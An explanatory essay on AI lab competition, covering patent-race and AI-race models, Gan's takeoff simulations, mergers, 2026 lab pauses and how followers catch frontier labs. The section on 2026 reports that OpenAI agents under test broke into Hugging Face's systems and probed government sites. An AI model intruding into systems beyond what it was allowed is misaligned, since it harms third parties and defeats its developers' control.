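Eighteen is too optimistic because researchers inside a single lab also duplicate each other's work. In the standard model of software progress, tripling the research effort less than doubles the pace if λ is 0.6. Labs also learn a lot from their rivals without merging. A merged lab may also try fewer approaches. Three labs can try three different designs for their next system, while a single management might choose one design and get it wrong.

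### Why rivals race

Since the 1970s, economists have modeled patent races, in which several firms compete to invent something and the winner gets the patent. In these models, each firm spends until another dollar no longer raises its expected winnings by a dollar. It ignores how improving its own chances reduces its rivals' chances.

In a very simple version, the patent is worth $100 billion and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A firm with no rivals would win with almost no spending. Two firms would spend $25 billion each, three about $22 billion and four about $19 billion. Total spending rises from $50 billion with two firms to $67 billion with three and $75 billion with four, even though each firm spends less.

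Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in later models firms can observe each other's progress, and that in some of them a firm that has fallen behind becomes discouraged. So the gap between labs matters as well as their number, and two labs a month apart may race harder than five labs with one far ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to AI in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster equals the winner's level of precautions.

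Suppose μ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. Suppose also that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. If every team's skill is known to all, the chances for the same numbers of teams rise to 67%, 75% and 83%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

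More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, if skill matters a lot (μ is 5) and teams consider a rival's success half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors still conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. Their model has no dates, so it shows how rivalry could make labs careless but not how much sooner AI would arrive.

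*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and how this affects when AGI arrives. If more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

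Above a certain number of firms, AGI becomes a bad bet for all of them, yet they keep racing to build it. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win (Dziuda, UChicago Harris, 2026).

A merger of leading labs can reduce the industry's total effort on speed while increasing the largest single effort. Suppose three labs have 30 units of resources each and put 60% into speed, which makes 18 units per lab and 54 in total. They then merge, feel less pressure and put only 40% of their combined 90 units into speed. The industry's total falls from 54 to 36, but the largest single effort doubles from 18 to 36. The merger will probably delay AGI if each lab's research adds independent chances of a breakthrough, but it will bring AGI forward if progress depends on how much one team can put into one system.

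### When rivals would rather wait

Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals don't always race. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. There is no danger while the better of the two AIs stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

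The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond that point:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research would last.
- If the danger is moderate, either racing or keeping pace can last. Both firms would prefer to keep pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing.
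- If the danger is high, keeping pace can last and permanent racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival doesn't.

The boundaries depend on how the firms' progress affects profits and on the pace of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Racing is the only lasting outcome when the effective hazard, an average measure of the danger, is below (1−g)(α−β). Above (1−g)α, racing is no longer a lasting outcome. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to keep the firms from racing.

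Keeping pace is harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that keeps its new systems secret for several months can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. In the moderate case, restraint lasts only if the rival can respond soon enough. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues' earlier finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But the teams in their model choose once and can't react, while real labs can change their plans every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react to each other looks more realistic.

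In two other models, restraint needs outside support. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from a catastrophe, for instance through legal liability. A racing model from RAND suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

### Racing through a takeoff

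The economist Li Gan puts numbers on how much racing might shorten a takeoff. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the takeoff starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its chips into safety research and chooses what share to put into making its AI more capable. Customers get the rest. The lab tries to maximise this payoff:

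payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

- H is the hazard, meaning the monthly risk of catastrophe from all the labs, added up over the takeoff. The chance that everyone survives is e^(−H).
- T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is the cost of waiting, 0.25% a month.
- B is what the company is worth even if it doesn't become the market leader.
- Π is the extra value of becoming the leader, which Gan sets at three times B, and p is the lab's chance of doing so. A lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

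Labs in this model race because they want to win the prize, which Gan calls the contest, and because each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which he calls the hazard externality.

Suppose three labs each put half of their chips into research, and one of them considers finishing a month later. The delay would leave more time for safety research and raise everyone's chance of survival from 25% to about 25.7%, a relative gain of 2.75%. But the lab would lose 0.25% by waiting and another 2.5% from its lower odds of winning the prize. The gain and the loss are equal, so the lab doesn't slow down.

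If all three labs finished a month later, the chance of survival would rise to about 27% and nobody's odds of winning would change. The only cost would be the 0.25% for waiting. The labs would therefore agree to slow down much further, if they could trust one another to do it. Gan calls this a common rule, and it produces a much longer takeoff:

| | Share of chips for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
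|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs whose speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither reason for racing has much effect alone. If labs still wanted the prize but each fully accounted for the danger from its own research, they would put 3.1% of their chips into research, and the takeoff would last about 37 months by Gan's formula. The effects of the two reasons multiply because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight.

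### How far to trust these numbers

Gan assumed the result for three racing labs. He took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that labs would put half of their chips into research. He then chose how much a head start matters so that three racing labs would behave this way. The model's own results are the differences between this case and the others.

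Those differences shrink if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule would allow 0.72% of chips for research, which shortens the takeoff from 69 months to about 48. If the chance is below about 12%, labs would put more than half of their chips into research even without a prize for winning. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. A lab's behaviour also depends on its leaders' estimate of the danger, which may be well below the true danger.

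The common rule is close to a complete stop at first. The takeoff still ends within six years because Gan assumes that each lab's chips double every six months, so each lab has almost 3,000 times as many by month 69. Someone would have to pay for all those chips while the labs used hardly any of them to improve their AI. Epoch AI estimates that two labs growing at about this rate would have most of the world's chips within five years. If the supply grew more slowly, the takeoff would take even longer with the same research share.

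The effect of the number of labs depends on another questionable assumption. Gan keeps the total danger the same when a lab joins the race, so each existing lab becomes less dangerous. A lab with many rivals then has less reason to slow down, because its own research is a smaller share of the danger. In his main case, this weaker reason to slow down accounts for nearly all of the difference between two, three and four labs. The private gain from finishing a month sooner hardly changes, at 2.5% with two labs, 2.75% with three and 2.7% with four.

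It seems more natural to assume that each lab's AI is equally dangerous however many other labs there are. Gan also tries this assumption, and finds that labs then race hardest when there are three of them and less hard when there are more. Rough interpolation between his results suggests that takeoff would take about 55 months with one lab, 20 with two, 19 with four and 20 with five. Adding a second lab therefore speeds up takeoff greatly, while adding a third, fourth or fifth changes the speed very little. In all the cases he calculates, more labs still increase the total danger, because each adds its own.

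Gan also assumes each new lab has its own full set of chips. That assumption fits a new competitor that brings new money, but not a merger, which combines chips that already exist.

### If every lab published everything

In Gan's model, labs that publish all their findings about capabilities at once slow down to the pace of the common rule, and the takeoff takes 69 months. People usually expect the opposite, that openness will speed up research because everyone can build on everyone else's discoveries.

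His argument has two steps:

1. If every finding reaches every lab immediately, all of them have equally good AI. No lab can get ahead through research, so research no longer improves its chance of winning the prize.
2. One lab's research now moves all the labs forward. With three equal labs, it causes a third of the industry's progress and a third of the industry's danger. Each lab therefore weighs the benefits of speed against the danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

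Publication has to be complete and immediate for this to work. A lab that can use a finding for a month before publishing it can gain a month's head start, which raises its odds against a rival by about 8%. Labs could also keep their best work private. Foreign labs could read everything too, and Gan leaves them out of the model. In practice, a lab with more chips might attract more customers even if its AI were no better than its rivals', so some of the contest would remain. The result mainly shows that labs race for an advantage that others can't copy. It doesn't predict what would happen if labs published some of their models a few months late, as some already do.

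Publishing also differs from letting inspectors see how advanced a lab is. Inspection can help labs trust each other, as Fudenberg and Koh find, but the leader keeps its methods and therefore its reason to race.

### Merging three labs

Gan doesn't work out what happens when three labs merge, but his formula allows it. Research in his model speeds up with the square root of the chips that a lab puts into it. If the new lab has three times as many chips, the length of the takeoff depends on how many of them it uses for research:

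| What the merged lab does | Share of chips for research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Puts in as much as it can | 95% | 9.8 months |
| Keeps the old share | 50% | 12.5 months |
| Keeps the old amount of research | 17% | 18 months |
| Has no rival and chooses its own pace | 0.02% | 69 months |

The same merger could therefore cut the takeoff to almost half its previous length or make it nearly four times as long. The outcome depends on both how fast the new lab could go (the pooling effect) and how fast it would want to go (the racing effect). The merger slows the takeoff only if the new lab cuts its research share to less than a third of the old lab's share.

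In the last row, the extra chips make no difference because a lab that already wants to go slower than it could leaves them to customers. Extra chips matter when a lab is using nearly all the chips it has, as the labs in Gan's four-lab race do. Real labs are short of chips, so they are probably closer to the labs in that race. A lab that suddenly had three times as many chips would very likely do more research and serve more customers.

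Merging three labs into one can leave strong rivals elsewhere. If even one remains, the merged lab has more chips than any of the three had alone and still has a rival to race against.

### What the labs did in 2026

Having few leading labs does not seem to be enough to produce restraint. In 2026, restraint was not evident, even though only two to five labs were at the frontier and the heads of several had warned publicly about catastrophe.

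OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

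These pauses slowed progress, but they were short, and none came from an agreement between labs. OpenAI stopped because its own agents had misbehaved, and it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Even a long pause by one lab does little to slow the frontier if a rival is close behind. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the follower catches up after three months and continues, so the frontier is delayed by about three months.

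In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the labs, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Slowing down depended on other companies and on the United States government, which would have to exempt the labs from antitrust law before they could negotiate. Amodei also suggested an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, though he considered it barely possible.

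OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the labs should pace frontier AI development and promised to let evaluators in too. xAI's head, Elon Musk, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk didn't commit his company to anything.

Evaluators don't slow a lab down, but they could make a later agreement easier to keep, because rivals would find out sooner if somebody cheated. The cuts that Anthropic required in METR's report show that there are limits to what rivals would learn this way.

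The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan observes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI.

Gan concludes that more safety research won't slow the race, because a lab gains as much as before by going faster. It might speed the race up if it makes AI safer. When he raises every lab's safety research from 5% of its chips to 25%, the racing labs feel safer and increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, which by his formula shortens the takeoff from 18 months to about 16. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, so the safety work is well worth doing, but it doesn't replace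 a limit on speed.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. It also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is a better example of restraint than the accord, because the company slowed its own development.

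Gan expects this kind of unilateral step to achieve little. If one of his three labs cut its research to almost nothing, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. They would finish after about 20 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall 27% as much as it would under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful because rivals in their model slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. Gan finds that rivals could either slow down or speed up. If the prize were small enough, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

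Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has stopped racing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the company is trying to reach superintelligence first to set an example of responsible behaviour, and that trying to get there first encourages other labs to race. He adds that a lab could set the same example from second place. This is a fair criticism, though a lab in second place has fewer customers and may have less influence over other labs.

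OpenAI has since suggested a way to measure the pace. Mowshowitz reports in his weekly roundup that it published the perplexity of its basic models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling score means the model is improving. If every lab published comparable scores soon after training, it would be harder for any of them to build up a hidden lead. Nobody has set a speed limit yet, but a measure like this could support one.

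By early December, the labs had agreed on audits, but any lab that slowed down had done so alone. Less than three months had passed since Amodei's first essay, and antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on limits. Still, having only a handful of labs hasn't been enough to produce a common limit on speed.

### A single merged or national project

Some people would prefer to have only one lab if separate labs can't agree to slow down. A single project would have no domestic rival and wouldn't have to repeat research another lab had already done. Its safety researchers could study every frontier system, and a government could inspect one organisation more easily than five. In Gan's model, a lone lab would choose a takeoff lasting 55 to 69 months, depending on how the danger changes with the number of labs.

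The main objection is that a national project would still have foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh think their two-firm model may also apply to the United States and China. If a Chinese project were as strong as an American one, Gan's results for two racing labs would apply, and takeoff would take roughly 20 to 28 months. A government might also create the project because it wanted to win that race. It would then have little reason to hold back, and three labs' worth of chips could shorten the takeoff to 10 to 12.5 months.

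If other governments believed that a national project would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, they might try to steal its work, sabotage its data centres or even start a war. A race between private labs carries some of this risk too, but a national project would be a clearer threat and an obvious target.

A government project would probably publish less than companies that have to sell their systems, so rivals and the public would learn about its progress later. That would make restraint between countries harder to maintain. The project would also give great power to whoever controlled it, with no competing lab to expose its mistakes.

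A cautious public project alongside the private labs avoids some of these problems. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that such a project could improve the outcome, because it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious when it falls behind, which a government that has spent heavily on it may find difficult to ensure.

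Unlike a merger, a common rule for separate labs would remove most of their reason to hurry without combining their chips. If the rule broke down, Gan's three labs would return to an 18-month race, whereas a merged project that stopped being cautious could finish in 10 to 12.5 months. But a rule would need inspectors and penalties, because every lab would gain by secretly speeding up.

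## How followers catch up with and overtake leaders

Labs race partly because their rivals are close behind, and rivals at the frontier have stayed close for years. A follower catches up when it reaches the leader's current level, and leapfrogs when it passes the leader. Leapfrogging always raises the world frontier, though often by very little, while catching up does not, because another lab already has an AI that good.

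The time lag is how long a follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so you can measure it only once the follower gets there. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most estimates instead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two measures agree only if both labs improve equally fast. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on some index, the follower gains 10, and they are 7 points apart. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need more than eight months to reach the leader's, and by then the leader will have gained about ten more points.

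### How abilities spread

Labs learn from each other's published research. Even a vague announcement helps, because a follower that knows a method works can stop spending on methods that don't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew little more than its general design built its own version, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original.

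Reasoning models spread at a similar pace. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, a lab can reproduce a method months before it releases a product that uses it.

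Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. This probably helps rich labs at least as much as poor ones, since rich labs can offer higher salaries. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can also send a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. By comparison, around four billion tokens were enough for DeepSeek to transfer much of the ability of its own reasoning model, R1, to smaller models.

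Distillation works less well as the receiving model gets smaller. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA, a hard science test, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scores 62% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scores 34%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, and Epoch AI thinks a follower still has to train its model on many tasks by trial and error. A leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best model private.

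Some labs publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anybody can run or modify it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A small company could rent enough chips to run such a model, but not nearly enough to train one. A thief who copied a secret model's weights would get the same benefit.

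| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods, or hints about them | Experiments and a full training run |
| Staff who change labs | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Salaries, experiments and a full training run |
| A leader's outputs | Examples of good answers | Access to the model and a smaller training run |
| Open weights | A finished model | Chips to run or adapt it |
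| Theft | A finished secret model | Chips to run it |
| Falling costs | The same ability from less computing | A smaller training run |

Only open weights and theft let a follower avoid most of the cost of training, and at best they bring it level with the lab whose model it copied. To overtake that lab, the follower has to add something of its own, such as a better method or more computing power. It can afford to add more if catching up was cheap.

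### How much computing a follower saves

As software improves, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI released a small model, gpt-oss-20b, that scores about ten points higher on the Capabilities Index. Training it took 5.5 × 10^23 operations, about a thirty-eighth as many. By this comparison, the computing needed to reach GPT-4's level fell about 4.5-fold a year. The true figure could be higher, because the small model is also better, or lower, because small models often learn from larger ones, whose training this comparison leaves out. The 4.5-fold estimate falls between the threefold and tenfold yearly gains in software efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

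Some followers save far more compute than this. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later, DeepSeek matched its score with a new version of R1 trained with about an eighth as many operations.

By a rough calculation, general software progress accounts for only part of the computing a follower saves. Suppose a follower trains a model with a tenth of the computing used for the leader's latest model, and matches the one the leader had five months ago. If the leader's training runs grow fivefold a year, that older model used about half as much computing as the latest, so the follower has matched it with a fifth of the computing it used. Five months of ordinary software progress, at threefold to tenfold a year, reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. The follower still has to reduce it by another factor of two to three,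 through distillation, copied methods or better engineering.

This agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's judgement that distillation can bring several-fold savings but probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two also spent far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hadn't spared them the cost of research. Leaders can also copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their weights.

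### Why a follower might try harder

Followers can overtake a leader even when the leader has more money and the followers mostly copy. Economists explain this by starting with what each firm stands to gain. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as its profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it doesn't.

Suppose one lab earns $10 billion a year from the leading model and a rival lab earns nothing. A better model would earn $15 billion a year for whichever lab had it. The rival would gain $15 billion a year, but the leader would gain only $5 billion, because its new model would replace its old one.

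The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the leader may still have more reason to invest. If the leader is certain that its rival will launch the better model unless it does so first, it can no longer count on the old $10 billion. Suppose that after the rival's launch the two would compete on price, leaving the leader with $4 billion and the rival with $8 billion. Launching first would earn the leader $15 billion instead of $4 billion. That gain of $11 billion is more than the $8 billion the rival could gain, so the leader will pay more to launch first.

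Reinganum, in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that nobody knows when research will succeed. Until somebody succeeds, the leader goes on earning from its old product, so by hurrying it brings forward the end of its own income. In a simple version of her model, each firm chooses an effort x, which sets its chance of success per year, at a yearly cost of c(x). If the winner takes the whole market, each firm increases its effort until:

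c′(x) = V − W

Here c′(x) is the cost of a little more effort, V is the value of winning, and W is the value of the firm's position before anyone has won. W is higher for the leader because it includes the income from the old product. If V is $50 billion, and W is $30 billion for the leader and $20 billion for the follower, the leader stops adding effort when it costs $20 billion per expected success. The follower continues up to $30 billion, so it tries harder and is more likely to win.

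Elsewhere, Reinganum extends this to a series of innovations. Each winner enjoys a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger overthrows it.

There is some evidence that real firms behave this way. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up, while being ahead reduced a firm's incentive to innovate. One is Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk-drive makers. Their products were easy to rank, because a drive that stored more data in the same space could win customers from every rival.

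Reinganum's result holds only if success is uncertain, the winner takes most of the market, and a firm's past research can't improve its present chances. The last condition fits AI badly, because a lab keeps the chips, code, data and experience from its earlier work. The leading AI lab may also have less to protect than the leader in her model, since its newest product will be out of date within months whatever the lab does.

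### When a small lead settles the race

A small lead can end a race when past research improves a competitor's chances of winning. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole find that a follower whose chances are almost as good as the leader's will still give up unless it can jump ahead.

Suppose two labs are competing for the same $10 billion prize, and one is a month ahead. Finishing at full speed would cost each lab $6 billion. If the leader can see everything its rival does, it speeds up whenever the rival does and finishes first. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out rather than spend $6 billion. The leader can then slow down because it no longer has a competitor.

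The follower stays in the race if it has some way to get ahead. It might work hard in secret for three months and take the lead before its rival notices, or the next step might depend partly on luck. In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied similar races in which progress was partly a matter of luck. They found that the leader tried harder than the follower and that both tried hardest when they were level, which is roughly the opposite of what Reinganum predicted.

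AI labs do most of their work in secret, and research is unpredictable, so under these models, a follower has good reason to continue. There is also no single prize, so a lab in second place can sell its AI model today and try again in a few months. A small lead might persuade followers to give up if labs came to believe that one system would decide the race and could see each other's progress.

### Who has led since 2023

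Epoch AI has worked out which released model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each point in time. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Many of these models replaced an earlier one from the same lab. A recount by company, using the scores that Epoch AI published in September, finds nine changes of leader:

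| Date | New leader | Model | Points above the old record | Days the lab stayed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
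| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | At least 84 |

The last row runs to 1 September, when the data end. Several margins are well within measurement error. An earlier edition of the index puts Fable 5 slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so the ninth change may not have happened. The website Globaia counts 12 changes from Epoch AI's data, but doesn't give the date or method of its count.

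Despite the seven-week median, only three companies have ever led. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, and whenever another lab passed it in that period, it regained the lead within 84 days.

The data don't fit Reinganum's idea of a complacent leader very well either. If the three labs were equally good, you'd expect the two that were behind to set about two thirds of the new records, or 11 of the 17, but they set nine. OpenAI beat its own record eight times, although some of those models were only stronger versions of one it had just released. Anthropic and Google never beat a record they held.

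Release dates can also hide which lab was ahead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161, more than two points above the record in Epoch AI's table at the time. Anthropic's staff had used some version of it since 24 February. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead for up to two months while the table shows OpenAI leading, unless OpenAI had an equally good unreleased model.

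### Rich labs that have never led

Meta and xAI can afford frontier models but have never had the best one. xAI came closest in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 0.6 points below the record. Epoch AI estimates, with great uncertainty, that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored three points higher.

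Being able to spend billions seems necessary for leading, but it clearly isn't sufficient. By September 2026, xAI's best model was about six points behind the record and Meta's about seven. Mint reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had told staff that a coming model, Watermelon, had caught up with GPT-5.5, but no Meta model in Epoch AI's September table had matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than any model from Meta or xAI, and about the same as Google's best.

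### How far behind the open models are

The lag between frontier and open-weight models roughly indicates how soon a frontier ability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI once estimated the average lag at three months. For models released since January 2026, it estimates a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month estimate of the lag is hard to reconcile with the 8-point gap, and may well be too short. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

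The lag also changes a great deal from one release to the next. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored at a level the frontier had passed seven months earlier. Kimi K3 came out a month later, and scaling01 estimates that the frontier had been at its level only 4.4 to 5.3 months before. Scaling01 expects the fastest Chinese labs to take longer to match Mythos Preview, nearly nine months from its release.

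Kimi K3 looked closer than that in Moonshot's own tests, where it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot included no serious mathematics or cybersecurity tests, and Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and presents Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Moonshot's results don't contradict his estimate, because its tests didn't seriously measure cyber abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

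Public tests may make followers in general look closer to the leaders than they are, because labs can train for them. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. Part of that difference could come from outside companies badly running the open models for private testers.

Chinese labs make most of the leading open-weight models, and Chinese models as a whole lag by a similar amount. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. But followers' models have become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money.

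### Whether any lab has a large secret

Although labs often overtake each other, they do have valuable secrets. OpenAI evidently knew or had something in 2023 that others lacked, since nobody passed GPT-4 for almost a year. The first reasoning models were also secret until OpenAI announced them, and the first rival to match o1-mini's score, DeepSeek's R1, came 130 days later. Since 2024, however, no secret has kept a lab in front for more than about seven months.

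Equal scores also don't prove that labs know the same things. One might have better training data and another a better way of using its chips, and each could improve suddenly if it learned the other's secret. Meta and xAI have failed to lead, which suggests that the top labs have know-how that is hard to buy, perhaps many small tricks rather than one big one.

None of this counts much against Yudkowsky's view of secrets, because the index compares labs that are all improving the same kind of system.

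### Whether a new method could put any rich lab ahead

Individual labs do improve in large steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Google's best score by about 8 points in ten weeks, but it raised the frontier by only 2 because OpenAI was already well ahead of Google's older models. Kimi K3 scored about 6 points more than Moonshot's previous best model, released twelve weeks earlier, but didn't move the frontier.

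Competition can therefore make progress at the frontier look smoother than progress inside any one lab. Suppose three labs each release one model a year, four months apart, and each model scores 12 points higher than the same lab's last one. Each release beats the one before it by 4 points, so the frontier rises in steps of 4. With only one of these labs, the frontier would rise just as fast over the year, but in steps of 12. Fewer labs could therefore mean bigger jumps in the best released AI, even if research goes no faster.

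In the nine changes of leader, the new leader was ahead by a median of 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. The only large margin came from a new method, OpenAI's reasoning models, which kept the company in front for 200 days. So a new method can suddenly give one lab a lead of several months.

It is much less clear that any rich lab could do this. OpenAI had led before and had plenty of computing power. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google also developed most of the other important ideas behind today's models, and argues that a lab needs a lot of computing power to test whether an idea works at scale. If a poorer lab found such a method, richer rivals might copy it and apply it with ten times as many chips. One case in two and a half years is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, but the three labs that have already led are the most likely to do it.

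### Whether copying discourages investment

A lab might spend less on research if it expects rivals to copy the results within months. So far there is little sign of this. Investment has grown enormously in the same years that followers have caught up fastest.

One reason may be that a lab can earn a lot without having the best model. Anthropic earned a lot from April to June 2026, although OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model for most of that quarter. Customers also choose by price, reliability and how well a model suits their work.

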